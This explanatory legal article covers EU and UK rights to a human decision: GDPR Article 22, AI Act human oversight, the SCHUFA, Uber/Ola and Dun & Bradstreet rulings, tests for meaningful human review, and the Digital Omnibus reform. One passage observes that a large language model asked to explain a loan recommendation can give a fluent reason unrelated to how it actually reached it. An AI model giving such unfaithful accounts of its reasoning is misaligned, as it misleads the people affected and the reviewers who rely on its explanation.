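# Legal rights to a human decision: what they require and whether they keep people in control

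## What is a right to a human decision, and where does it come from?

A right to a human decision is a legal rule that bars organisations from leaving certain decisions about people entirely to a machine, or lets the person affected insist that a human review the result. Such rules cover loans, job applications, welfare benefits, policing and court judgments. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for companies that build and use AI systems, and other laws reserve particular decisions for a judge, an official or an employee.

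A German loan case illustrates how such a right works. A lender refused a consumer credit because of her score from SCHUFA, a private company that collects consumers' financial data and rates their creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase anything incorrect. SCHUFA gave her score as 85.96% and described its method in general terms, but refused to disclose more, citing business confidentiality (Nathan Genicot, *To Score Is to Decide*, Verfassungsblog, 2023).

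The rights of an applicant in her position depend largely on how the lender reached its refusal. If software alone produced it, the lender needs a legal ground for deciding that way. Where that ground is a contract or her explicit consent, Article 22 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), entitles her to have a person at the lender intervene, to put her side and to contest the outcome. It does not entitle her to the loan. If a loan officer weighed the score together with her payslips before refusing, Article 22 does not help her, because it covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing". Her own case fell between these two, since a low SCHUFA score led the bank to refuse in almost every instance. On those facts, the EU Court of Justice held in December 2023 that the score was itself a decision.

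### Who answers for the decision

The GDPR places its duties on the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to process personal data. The lender is a controller for its loan decisions, and SCHUFA is one for its scoring. The AI Act divides responsibility between providers, which develop AI systems or place them on the market, and deployers, which use them. A bank that buys scoring software is both a deployer under the AI Act and a controller under the GDPR, while the software company is the provider.

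A score that a bank buys in this way is often only decision support, meaning a score, ranking, summary or draft that a machine gives to the person who formally decides. It is harder to establish whether that person really decides anything. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong, and a loan officer with two hundred files to review has little reason to resist it. It therefore matters for nearly every rule in this field whether human involvement is meaningful or only token review. Meaningful involvement requires someone with the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome, whereas token review is sign-off that in practice never changes what the machine proposed.

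After making little progress on her own, the SCHUFA applicant took her case to the Data Protection Commissioner of the state of Hesse. Every EU country has a data protection authority like this, which enforces the GDPR, hears complaints and can fine controllers. The commissioner turned her down, and she challenged that decision before the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU Court of Justice what Article 22 means. When a national court asks such a question, the Court of Justice gives a binding interpretation of EU law, and the national court applies it to the facts and decides the dispute.

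### Four kinds of rule

Laws on this subject put the human being at different points in the procedure, and they also differ in whom they oblige to act.

A ban on solely automated decisions, meaning those an organisation reaches without meaningful human involvement, binds the controller before it decides. The controller must either bring a person into the decision or find an exception in the law. The applicant does not have to do anything, and she may never learn that the rule protected her. Under a right to object, which is easily confused with a ban, a machine may go on deciding about everyone who does not object. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, pointed out that Belgium and Norway had implemented the same European provision in these two ways, with Belgium prohibiting the decisions and Norway giving each person a right to refuse them. Article 22 is worded as a right, though Genicot's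 Verfassungsblog article treats it as a prohibition.

Review on request happens after the decision, and only if the affected person asks for it. The GDPR calls this human intervention, and the controller must find someone to look at the case. When the EU was revising its consumer credit rules, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises EU lawmakers on privacy, recommended giving consumers the right to request and obtain a human assessment when a lender assesses their creditworthiness by automated means (EDPS, 2021). Such a right helps only people who know that software refused them and are persistent enough to complain. It also secures only a second look. On Bygrave's reading of the provision that preceded Article 22, a person who objected could make the controller critically review the criteria behind the decision but could not make it change them.

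The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems for as long as they are in use. These are systems in uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit, benefits, policing and courts. Under the current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 14* as consolidated to 27 July 2026, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider either builds in safeguards or specifies measures for the deployer to carry out. The people the deployer assigns to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. These duties apply even if nobody complains. But Article 14 does not generally require a person to look at each case, so a well-supervised system could still issue a refusal that nobody has read. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a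 face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though lawmakers can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Finally, the law may reserve a decision for a human office-holder or employee, such as a judge or a tax official. That person must act when the decision is made, whether or not anybody asks. They may still receive decision support from machines. How much support is acceptable is a separate question, and the French parliament was already setting limits on it in the 1970s.

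### From the French act of 1978 to the AI Act

France adopted its data protection act in January 1978. The final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), begins by declaring that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, private life or individual and public liberties. Article 2 restricts the use of automated profiles in decisions that involve an assessment of human behaviour. Courts may not base such a decision on an automated profile of the person. For administrative and private decisions, the profile may not be the *sole* basis ("seul fondement"). A bank or a ministry could thus consult a profile as long as something else also went into the decision.

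Article 3 of the act also gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when someone relied on the results against them. To enforce these rules, the act created a regulator, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés, whose seventeen members took instructions from no authority. The commission could do most of what a data protection authority does today: hear complaints, inspect computer systems on site, issue warnings and report offences to the public prosecutor.

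Few countries followed, and Bygrave names only Portugal, in 1991, and Spain, in 1992, as having similar provisions before the EU legislated. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed its own version in 1990. It kept close to the French wording on administrative and private decisions but had no equivalent of the French sentence about courts. A 1992 redraft limited the rule to decisions that adversely affect a person. In it, the Commission explained that a lender could approve a loan based on an automatic risk assessment alone. If the score was negative, the lender had to safeguard the applicant's interests, for instance by delaying its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

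Only a weaker form of that idea survived. Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive, European Union (1995), obliged member states to grant every person the right not to be subject to a decision that has legal effects for them or significantly affects them, and that rests solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. There were two exceptions. A law could authorise such decisions if it also laid down safeguards. An organisation could make them in connection with a contract if the person got what they had asked for or if suitable measures protected their interests, "such as arrangements allowing him to put his point of view". Article 15 did not mention a human reviewer, but Article 12 gave people access to the logic involved in automated decisions about them.

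Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards that the data practices of the time could easily topple, because it applied only if all its conditions held and several were ambiguous. He still thought the principle belonged in data protection laws everywhere. He considered its prospects outside Europe poor, partly because the EU had just concluded a data transfer agreement with the United States that left it out.

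The GDPR replaced the Directive and changed the rule in several respects. As a regulation, it applies directly, whereas the Directive required member states to pass their own laws. Article 22 no longer requires that the processing be meant to evaluate personal aspects. It names human intervention and the right to contest the decision, and it restricts automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health data. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, a chapter that compares the two articles, finds the newer one stronger on its face but also raises doubts. Article 22 also allows a solely automated decision if the person has given explicit consent, a change that clearly helps controllers. The Commission had refused to accept this ground in 1992 because, for example, a job-seeker does not deal with an employer on equal terms.

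With the AI Act of 2024, EU lawmakers shifted their focus from individual decisions to the systems behind them. A controller can comply with the GDPR by putting a person between the score and the outcome. The AI Act addresses whether that person has the means to disagree, and its Article 14 mentions automation bias. The Act supplements Article 22 of the GDPR, so a bank that uses a high-risk scoring system can owe duties under both laws.

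Neither law is settled. A first set of amendments to the AI rules was adopted on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The GDPR part of the same package is not yet agreed. The member states have settled their position, and according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), speaking for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the reform would loosen Article 22 by letting a company justify automation by how it designed its own service.

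### The reasons lawmakers gave

The European Commission was most explicit about the chance to take part in a decision and dispute it. In 1990, in a passage Bygrave quotes, it said the rule protected a person's interest in participating in decisions that matter to them, and warned that large institutions could otherwise decide solely on the basis of someone's "data shadow". Two years later it added a concern about accountability. It said a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

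Dignity has less support in the legislative record. The French act mentions human identity, and the preamble to the 1995 Directive states that data-processing systems should serve people and respect their fundamental rights. Bygrave drew the stronger conclusion that being judged by a machine can sometimes insult a person's integrity and dignity, even without material loss. Error correction, by contrast, appears throughout these laws as a practical matter. Under the Sénat's 1977 text, a person could demand the correction of inaccurate, incomplete or outdated information, and the organisation holding the file normally bore the burden of proof in a dispute. The GDPR's preamble likewise says that controllers should correct whatever makes personal data inaccurate and keep the risk of error low.

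These reasons support different rules. A competent review afterwards may be enough to correct errors or give people a chance to contest the decision. Accountability requires a person who is answerable for the decision when it is made. If being judged by a machine is itself the insult, a later review comes too late, and the only remedy is to ban the automated decision or reserve it for a person. The argument from error is also the most vulnerable to better software, since it weakens once the machine makes fewer mistakes than the staff.

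## When does the GDPR treat a decision as made by a machine?

Article 22(1) of the GDPR applies only when there is a decision, the decision is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The leading authority on all three conditions is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA credit-scoring case, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 22 for the first time.

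### A ban that applies without a complaint

Lawmakers phrased the article as a "right not to be subject" to such decisions, which could mean either a right to object or a ban with exceptions for contracts, authorising laws and explicit consent.

If Article 22 only gives people a right to object, an employer that uses software to sort job applications does not breach it until an applicant finds out and objects. If the article is a ban, the employer needs an exception before it switches the software on, and a data protection authority can act without waiting for a complaint.

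The Court held that Article 22(1) lays down "a prohibition in principle", which a controller can infringe even if the person concerned never invokes it. The SCHUFA applicant herself had not asked for a human decision. The Court dealt with the point in a single paragraph, with little argument, but the structure of the article supports its reading. If silence were enough to make an automated decision lawful, an exception for explicit consent would be almost unnecessary.

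Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but a 2025 statute relaxed the British version except where sensitive data are involved. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026), the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The ICO still has to say what counts as a solely automated decision, so its guidance remains useful for comparison, although it is no longer an interpretation of EU law.

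### What counts as a decision, and when its effects are serious enough

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court read the word broadly, relying on the GDPR's preamble, where a decision "may include a measure" and the automatic refusal of an online loan application is an example. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) takes about the widest view possible in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), its opinion for the state secretary responsible for tax. It counts any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual as a decision. The Dutch text of the GDPR uses *besluit*, which has a much narrower technical meaning in Dutch administrative law, and the authority warned officials not to use that meaning for the GDPR. Otherwise a computer could change someone's legal position without taking a "decision", and the person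 would have no protection.

The British draft is somewhat narrower. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that a decision in automated decision-making (ADM) involves some evaluation or analysis of personal information. A shop's till makes no such decision when it rejects a payment card, because it only applies a choice the shop made in advance. A lettings platform does make one if it studies a person's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and then blocks them from expensive properties. This distinction will be hard to maintain for welfare rules, where a fixed threshold can do more harm than most predictions.

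Because "decision" is read so widely, the GDPR excludes trivial cases mainly by requiring serious effects. Legal effects are the easier kind to identify. A tax assessment, a fine or the refusal of a licence changes what a person owes or may do. For other effects, the EU's data protection authorities set out some criteria in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018, usually cited as WP251. As the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens summarises them, an effect is significant if it can seriously alter someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, if it lasts, or, at the extreme, if it leads to exclusion or discrimination. According to the ICO, a freeze on a bank account for suspected fraud can qualify, but film recommendations from a streaming service usually will not.

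The Dutch authority applied these ideas to tax returns. Software assesses some returns automatically and passes others to an official for a manual check. An automatic assessment has legal effects. Passing a return to an official has none yet, and the authority does not normally regard the extra time and effort of a light, expected check as significant. Nor does it normally regard as significant the higher chance that a check will expose errors that count against the taxpayer. But if the software picks the same person year after year, or if the tax office stores the risk mark or shares it for other uses, the selection can have significant effects whatever the official later decides about the return.

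The assessment depends on how a type of decision can affect people, not just on the outcome in one case. A decision with a favourable outcome can therefore still fall under the article, as the Dutch authority concluded from the Uber and Ola rulings discussed below. The British draft reaches a similar result in practice, because a controller that cannot confidently tell which people it seriously affects should apply the safeguards to everyone.

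### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because it sent information to its contractual partners and they chose whether to lend. The commissioner in Hesse rejected the complaint in June 2020 because the applicant had not shown that SCHUFA was breaking the German rules on scoring. The Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023, more than five years after she complained.

People subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case, had noticed that SCHUFA's argument could leave an applicant unable to get this information from either SCHUFA or the bank. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide it, because SCHUFA had not made the decision. The bank might have to provide it but could not, because SCHUFA had not told the bank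 how it weighed the data.

On the first of the three conditions, the Court of Justice held that the concept of a decision was broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. It treated the second as met because nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the third, it relied in paragraph 48 on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". It concluded that a score with that much influence affected the consumer significantly at the very least.

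The Court also reasoned that if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another make the decision, even when the score had settled the outcome. It therefore held that a credit agency itself takes an automated individual decision when it calculates a score and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to establish, implement or terminate a contract. The agency must then rely on an exception in Article 22(2) or stop calculating scores for that use.

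This is a sensible answer to the problem before the Court, and it also unsettled a common assumption. *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* (Noguera, 2024) reports that firms had generally believed Article 22 would not apply if a person took the last step before a loan decision that relied heavily on a score.

### What the Court left open

The Court did not define "strongly", and it described the link between score and outcome in three ways that do not mean the same thing. The test in its ruling is whether the lender draws strongly on the score. In its reasoning, the Court also referred to a "determining role", and the evidence was that low scores led to refusal in almost all cases. A bank that refuses seventy of every hundred low scorers may well draw strongly on the score without letting it determine the result, and the Court gave no figure for deciding such a case.

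Genicot pointed out in his Verfassungsblog article that whether a score is a decision depends on what the buyer does with it, so the same score can count as a decision at one bank but not at another. But the credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know whether a bank, landlord, employer or insurer will buy the score, or how they will use it. He suggested going further than the Court and treating every credit agency score as a decision. He pointed to American law, which requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers regardless of later use.

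In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, practising lawyers Boardman and Lölfing write that credit agencies' contracts typically tell lenders to consider factors besides the score. They conclude that the ruling starts from a "questionable premise" and covers only cases in which the provider's input strongly influences the decision. They are right about the limit, because the holding is conditional on strong reliance. Their point about contracts is less convincing, because such a clause does not show that lenders follow it, and the Wiesbaden court had found that low scores almost always led to refusal.

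It is also unclear what difference it makes if a person at the bank is involved in the decision. Noguera describes the refusal as the work of a bank employee, but the Court made no such finding and did not examine how the bank reached its decision. In a 2025 letter published by the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, the government nonetheless interprets the judgment as covering cases that depend mainly on an automatically generated score, even if a person takes the final decision. That reading fits the Court's concern about circumvention, because the gap in protection would reopen if any employee's approval could make the score merely preparatory again.

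Even so, dividing the work between the agency and the bank makes a later review difficult. Someone at SCHUFA could recheck the score but not grant the loan, while a loan officer could grant the loan but would not know why the score was low. The Court did not explain how human intervention should work when the people who understand the score and the people who can grant the loan are at different companies.

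The Wiesbaden court had to decide whether German law permitted the scoring. Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act allows the use of scores in contract decisions if, among other things, the data are demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method and are not exclusively address data. The Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that this was enough, because the paragraph regulates how companies use a score but not how an agency produces one. The Court of Justice left the issue to them, but said that SCHUFA would have no legal basis and would automatically be in breach of the ban if paragraph 31 did not validly authorise the scoring. Even if it did, the scoring would still have to comply with the GDPR's general principles, and German law could not fix in advance the balance between the interests of agencies and consumers.

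The Hamburg data protection authority said the ruling applied beyond credit, to AI-based decision-making systems more generally. Boardman and Lölfing call this an overstatement, since an AI system's output may be only one of several factors in a decision. But the court's reasoning is not specific to loans. A recruitment company is in much the same position as SCHUFA if it ranks candidates for an employer who interviews only the top ten.

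The Dutch tax opinion shows how the judgment can affect public bodies. In the regulator's analysis, passing a return to an official is not a problem as long as the official really decides. If officials almost always confirmed the selection software's flags, the selection would start to resemble SCHUFA's score. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, has acknowledged that the regulator raised this concern about its work. The concern was that meaningful human involvement did not always follow a selection, or that the administration could not yet prove that it did.

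### How much a person has to do

According to the summary of the 2018 guidelines in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a decision is solely automated unless a person plays a meaningful part in it. The part must be more than symbolic, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines thus rule out a literal reading of "solely", which would make Article 22 very easy to avoid because somebody handles almost every file.

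The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed the question in three rulings on 4 April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment. Drivers from London, supported by their union, had asked the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola how their algorithms matched passengers with drivers, set fares and calculated the probability of fraud. In one case, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber told drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud, and they lost much of their income without any personal contact with the company about it.

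Uber replied that its staff had reviewed what the software flagged. The court of first instance accepted this, but the appeal court found on the facts that the reviews were not much more than a "purely symbolic act" (as translated by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers). The deactivations were therefore solely automated.

The drivers' request for information depended on that finding. The appeal court held that the right to an explanation of the logic applies only to decisions that fall under Article 22, so the drivers would have had no right to one if a human had genuinely reviewed the decisions. The effects were easy to establish. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that the systems affected how much work drivers got and what they earned, that the decisions recurred, and that an accusation of fraud could lead to someone losing a taxi licence. The court granted most of the requests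 but rejected one driver's.

The drivers did not get their answers immediately after winning. In October 2023 a lower court in Amsterdam found that Uber had not complied with the appeal ruling. The drivers' union, ADCU, put the resulting penalties at €584,000 in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

The case shows that Article 22, and the explanation that comes with it, no longer apply once a company has a capable person review the machine's output, even if the software still shaped most of the outcome. Metikoš objects to this because people may need an explanation just as much when an algorithm played a decisive supporting role. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for such information although the decision was not fully automated. EPIC, an American privacy group, similarly complains that the British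 guidance deals with "an extremely narrow area" of automated decision-making. The objection is fair, but it concerns the reach of the law more than the test for human involvement, and a lower threshold would not make token reviewers any better.

### What regulators look for in a reviewer

The British draft describes the reviewer in more detail than the other documents discussed here. The ICO expects a person to assess the decision while the outcome can still change, and to have the discretion and authority to alter it. The reviewer should be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should take the relevant data into account. This applies to every decision the organisation makes about someone. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement.

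A decision can also be solely automated even if people are involved somewhere in the process. The system's designers do not count, because they finished their work before the case arose, and neither does a clerk who only types in the data. A bank that lets software set credit limits and has staff review a case only when the customer challenges the result is still making solely automated decisions. By contrast, a human resources manager makes the decision herself if she receives an automatic alert about an employee's lateness, reviews the attendance data and then chooses to issue a warning. The ICO also advises particular caution with profiling, because its complexity makes it hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge the result.

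This guidance is still a draft. The ICO (2026) took comments until 29 May 2026, and the law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected a final version later that year. But the draft is consistent with the older European standard, and it is more specific on some points than the 2018 guidelines.

The Dutch authority puts more weight on knowledge of the system. An official who follows up an automated selection must know how the selection rule or algorithm works and how it influences the final decision. The organisation must also be able to account for this, so that the person selected can defend themselves in court. This standard is hard to meet with a commercial model whose supplier keeps the weights secret. On a strict view, a loan officer who cannot find out how a SCHUFA score was calculated is poorly equipped to review it, however senior she is. She may still be able to decide the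 loan if she has enough other information to reach her own conclusion.

The Dutch data protection authority has suggested ways to test whether a human review is real. It consulted on the subject in March 2025 and announced the finished guidance that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*, the consultation draft proposed counting how often an assessor rejects the algorithm's outcome, as a starting point for further investigation. It also recommended deliberately giving assessors misleading data or outputs to see whether they notice. The authority added that the organisation must correct the process when the tests go badly and may not shift responsibility for the whole system onto the assessor.

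The ICO had suggested something similar years earlier. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's view that risk reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show they genuinely assessed its output. Their decisions may count as solely automated. Reviewers must also be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system.

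Together, these sources turn the four requirements of meaningful involvement (authority, competence, information and time) into a working test. The reviewer must have information about the person beyond the system's output. On timing, the British draft mainly requires the review to come before the decision takes effect, but the reviewer also needs enough time to do it. Somebody who has thirty seconds per file cannot take the relevant data into account, even if her job description says she must. As proof of involvement, the sources add a record of what the reviewer did, including the outcomes she changed.

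A record of how often a reviewer disagrees with the system is not conclusive evidence of whether she is exercising judgment. She may never disagree because she is not paying attention or because the system is nearly always right, and if she disagrees often, she may be correcting errors or adding her own. No source discussed here sets a minimum rate of changed outcomes, and it is hard to see how one could, since a quota would give clerks a reason to overturn decisions at random.

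### A clerk and a hundred loan applications

Suppose a bank buys scores from an agency. A hundred applicants score below the bank's cut-off, a clerk signs off every file, and the bank refuses 97 of them. That rate resembles the "almost all cases" of the SCHUFA judgment, but whether the bank's refusals were solely automated depends on what the clerk could do and actually did.

In the worst version, she sees only a name, a score and a recommendation, and her only button is "confirm". The three approvals come from an automatic rule that spares customers with large savings accounts. All hundred decisions, including the approvals, are solely automated despite her signature, so the bank needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2).

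If the bank gives the clerk a second button marked "override" but requires her to justify each use to a manager who reviews her productivity every month, she has formal authority. Whether she has it in practice depends on what happens to clerks who use the button, and a bank that marks them down for overrides will struggle to show that its human reviews are meaningful. If she also has two hundred files a day and no documents apart from the score, the case is barely better than the first one. Her three approvals would be some evidence that she influenced the outcome for those three applicants, but little evidence that she did so for the other 97.

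The result changes when she can form her own view. Suppose she can approve a loan without asking anyone, knows what the score covers and where it tends to go wrong, and has twenty minutes to read payslips, bank statements and the applicant's explanation of an old debt. She also writes down her reasons for each decision. She now makes the bank's decisions, so Article 22 no longer applies to them, even though she still refuses 97 people, most of whom may be unable to afford the loan.

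The bank could test this without waiting for a complaint by slipping twenty files into her work where the score is wrong for an obvious reason, for example because the agency has confused the applicant with someone of the same name. If she catches eighteen, she probably agrees with most scores because they are good, but if she catches only two, she is confirming whatever appears on the screen, even though she has the payslips in the folder.

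If the bank instead has her examine ten of the hundred files thoroughly and she reverses three refusals, only those ten applicants have had meaningful human involvement. The other ninety refusals remain solely automated under the British draft's rule on spot checks. The bank also now has reason to suspect that many of those ninety were wrong, because if the ten files were typical, about 27 of them should have been reversed too.

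A human review keeps a decision from being solely automated only if it happens before the decision is made. If the bank sends the refusal letters first and the clerk looks only at the files of people who write back, she is providing human intervention after a solely automated decision, however good her work is. The bank therefore still needed an exception to the ban when it sent the letters. If the same clerk, with the same powers, reviewed the files the day before the letters went out, the decisions would fall outside the ban.

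The agency's position has to be assessed separately, because after SCHUFA its score can itself be a decision. The 97 refusals suggest that the clerk follows the score, but they do not prove it, since the same low income may produce both the low score and the refusal. One way to find out is to look at applicants with equally weak payslips and *good* scores. If she refuses nearly all of them as well, she is deciding on income and the bank does not draw strongly on the score. If she approves them, her decisions depend on the score, and the agency has probably taken an automated decision even though a competent person at the bank signed the refusal.

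## When may a machine decide lawfully, and what is the person owed?

Article 22(2) of the GDPR permits a solely automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on one of these exceptions must still protect the person's interests and be able to explain how the system reached its result.

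### Contract, law and consent

The EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines illustrate the contract exception with an employer who advertises a job and receives tens of thousands of applications. The employer may have no practical way to find suitable candidates unless software first sifts out irrelevant applications, so the sift may be necessary for entering into a contract. The number of applications matters because the guidelines treat automation as unnecessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists, and a recruiter could read forty applications in a day.

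On a looser reading, "necessary" refers to the decision, not to how the controller makes it. A bank cannot lend without deciding whether to lend, so the credit decision is necessary for the contract whether a person or a program makes it. The wording of Article 22(2)(a) allows this reading, because it says that "the decision" must be necessary. But that decision is the one Article 22(1) describes as based solely on automated processing, which favours the strict reading. The Court of Justice's approach to a neighbouring rule also favours the strict reading. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that companies may process personal data as necessary for a contract only if the processing is objectively indispensable to that contract.

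Taken literally, though, the strict reading means the exception would almost never apply, since a company with enough staff could have a human take nearly any decision. The dispute is really about how much cost and delay a company must accept before it may automate, which the GDPR does not specify.

The exception for decisions authorised by law mostly serves public bodies. The GDPR's preamble gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example. The Dutch act that implements the GDPR allows solely automated decisions that are necessary to meet a legal obligation or carry out a public task, provided they do not rely on profiling. A Dutch agency could let software calculate a benefit from the ages of a family's children, but it would need another legal ground to refuse the benefit because software predicted that the parents were dishonest. The authorising law must itself contain suitable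 safeguards.

A bank might seek explicit consent by offering customers a choice between an instant answer from software and a loan officer's answer within three days. A customer who chooses the instant answer and confirms this in a separate statement has probably given valid consent, which she may later withdraw. Her consent would not be free if the bank never processed the applications waiting for a loan officer. Employers will find the consent exception hard to use because of the unequal footing that the Commission pointed to in 1992.

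Fewer legal grounds are available when a decision uses sensitive data such as health records. A life insurer whose software sets premiums from medical files cannot rely on the contract alone. It needs either the customer's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must have suitable safeguards in both cases.

### What a request for a human achieves

When a controller relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a bank's software refuses her a loan because of a debt she has already repaid, she can send the receipt and insist that somebody at the bank look at it.

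These minimum rights do not automatically apply when a law authorises the decision. In that case the legislature chooses the safeguards, and Article 22 only requires them to be suitable. The preamble lists human intervention among the safeguards for every permitted decision, but a preamble cannot create a duty that the article leaves out.

Article 22(3) specifies little about the reviewer. The human intervention comes from the controller, so the applicant has no right to an independent reviewer, and the article does not exclude the employee who chose the software's cut-off. The 2018 guidelines, which do not bind courts, fill part of this gap. Under them, the reviewer needs authority and competence, as for any meaningful review, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant has added.

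The GDPR sets only a general deadline for responding to requests. A controller must tell people within one month what it has done about their request, and it can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous. It does not have to suspend the decision in the meantime. If a letting agency's software rejects a tenant, she may win her review after someone else has moved into the flat.

The article also does not say when the reviewer must change the outcome. Suppose the loan officer reads the receipt, accepts that the customer repaid the debt, and confirms the refusal because the bank does not lend to anyone who has ever missed a payment. A human has intervened and the customer has given her side, but it is less clear whether she has been able to *contest* the decision. The word suggests that the bank must at least answer her argument, but Article 22 does not require written reasons.

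### The explanation owed

A person cannot easily contest a decision without knowing what produced it. Article 15 of the GDPR, which the Uber and Ola drivers invoked, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions. Only the GDPR's preamble mentions an explanation of the individual decision, and lawyers long disagreed about whether a general description of the system was enough.

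The Court of Justice settled much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved. She asked the Vienna city authorities to enforce that ruling, but they refused, saying the agency had already disclosed enough. She challenged the refusal, and the administrative court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the agency owed her.

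The Court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to produce the result. The agency could not simply hand over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or describe every step in detail, because neither would be intelligible enough. The Court suggested telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result. For instance, a customer might learn that she would have passed if the agency had recorded one recent change of address instead of three. She could then check the addresses, or argue that moving house has little to do with whether she pays her phone bill. The Court said the right serves this purpose, since people need the information to express their view and contest the decision effectively.

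This kind of explanation is limited because several changes might each have reversed the result, and a company that may choose which one to mention has an incentive to pick the least embarrassing.

Decisions made with opaque systems are harder to explain. A traditional scorecard adds up points for known factors, so the agency can recalculate the score with one factor altered. A large language model that reads an application and recommends refusal has no such list of points. It can produce a fluent reason on request, but that reason may have little to do with how it arrived at the recommendation. The Court asked for the principles *actually* applied, and its judgment contains no exemption for controllers that do not understand their own software. The controller could run the application again with some details changed and report which changes made a difference. That would be better evidence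 than the model's stated reason, but it would cover only the changes tried.

The Court also limited what companies can withhold as trade secrets. Austrian law generally excluded access where disclosure would endanger a business or trade secret, and the Court held that a member state may not fix the outcome in advance. A controller that invokes secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The person may still receive less than she asked for, but a credit agency can no longer end the matter by citing business confidentiality, as SCHUFA did.

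### The Digital Omnibus

Lawmakers can loosen the ban by widening its exceptions, as the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus (law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, *EU proposes sweeping reforms to the GDPR, cookie rules, Data Act*, 2025). The package followed the 2024 Draghi report, which warned that complex EU laws were stifling innovation and growth, according to Clifford Chance's summary (2025).

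The Commission's text, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), rewrote the first two paragraphs of Article 22. It replaced the person's right not to be subject to an automated decision with a rule that a controller may take such decisions only where one of the three existing exceptions applies. It also added that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if the controller could have taken it by other means. Recital 38, the matching paragraph of the preamble, specified that the possibility of a human decision does not prevent the controller from automating. The text left the safeguards in Article 22(3) unchanged.

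Under this wording, the employer with forty applicants would no longer have to use a recruiter just because one could read the applications. Recital 38 does ask controllers to choose the less intrusive of several equally effective solutions, but only among automated ones, so it does not require them to consider a human decision.

There is a reasonable case for the change. Under the strict reading, whether a system is lawful depends on a guess about how many staff a company ought to hire, and neither the company nor its customers can know the answer beforehand. Many people would also rather have an instant decision on a small loan application, and those who dislike the decision could still ask for a human.

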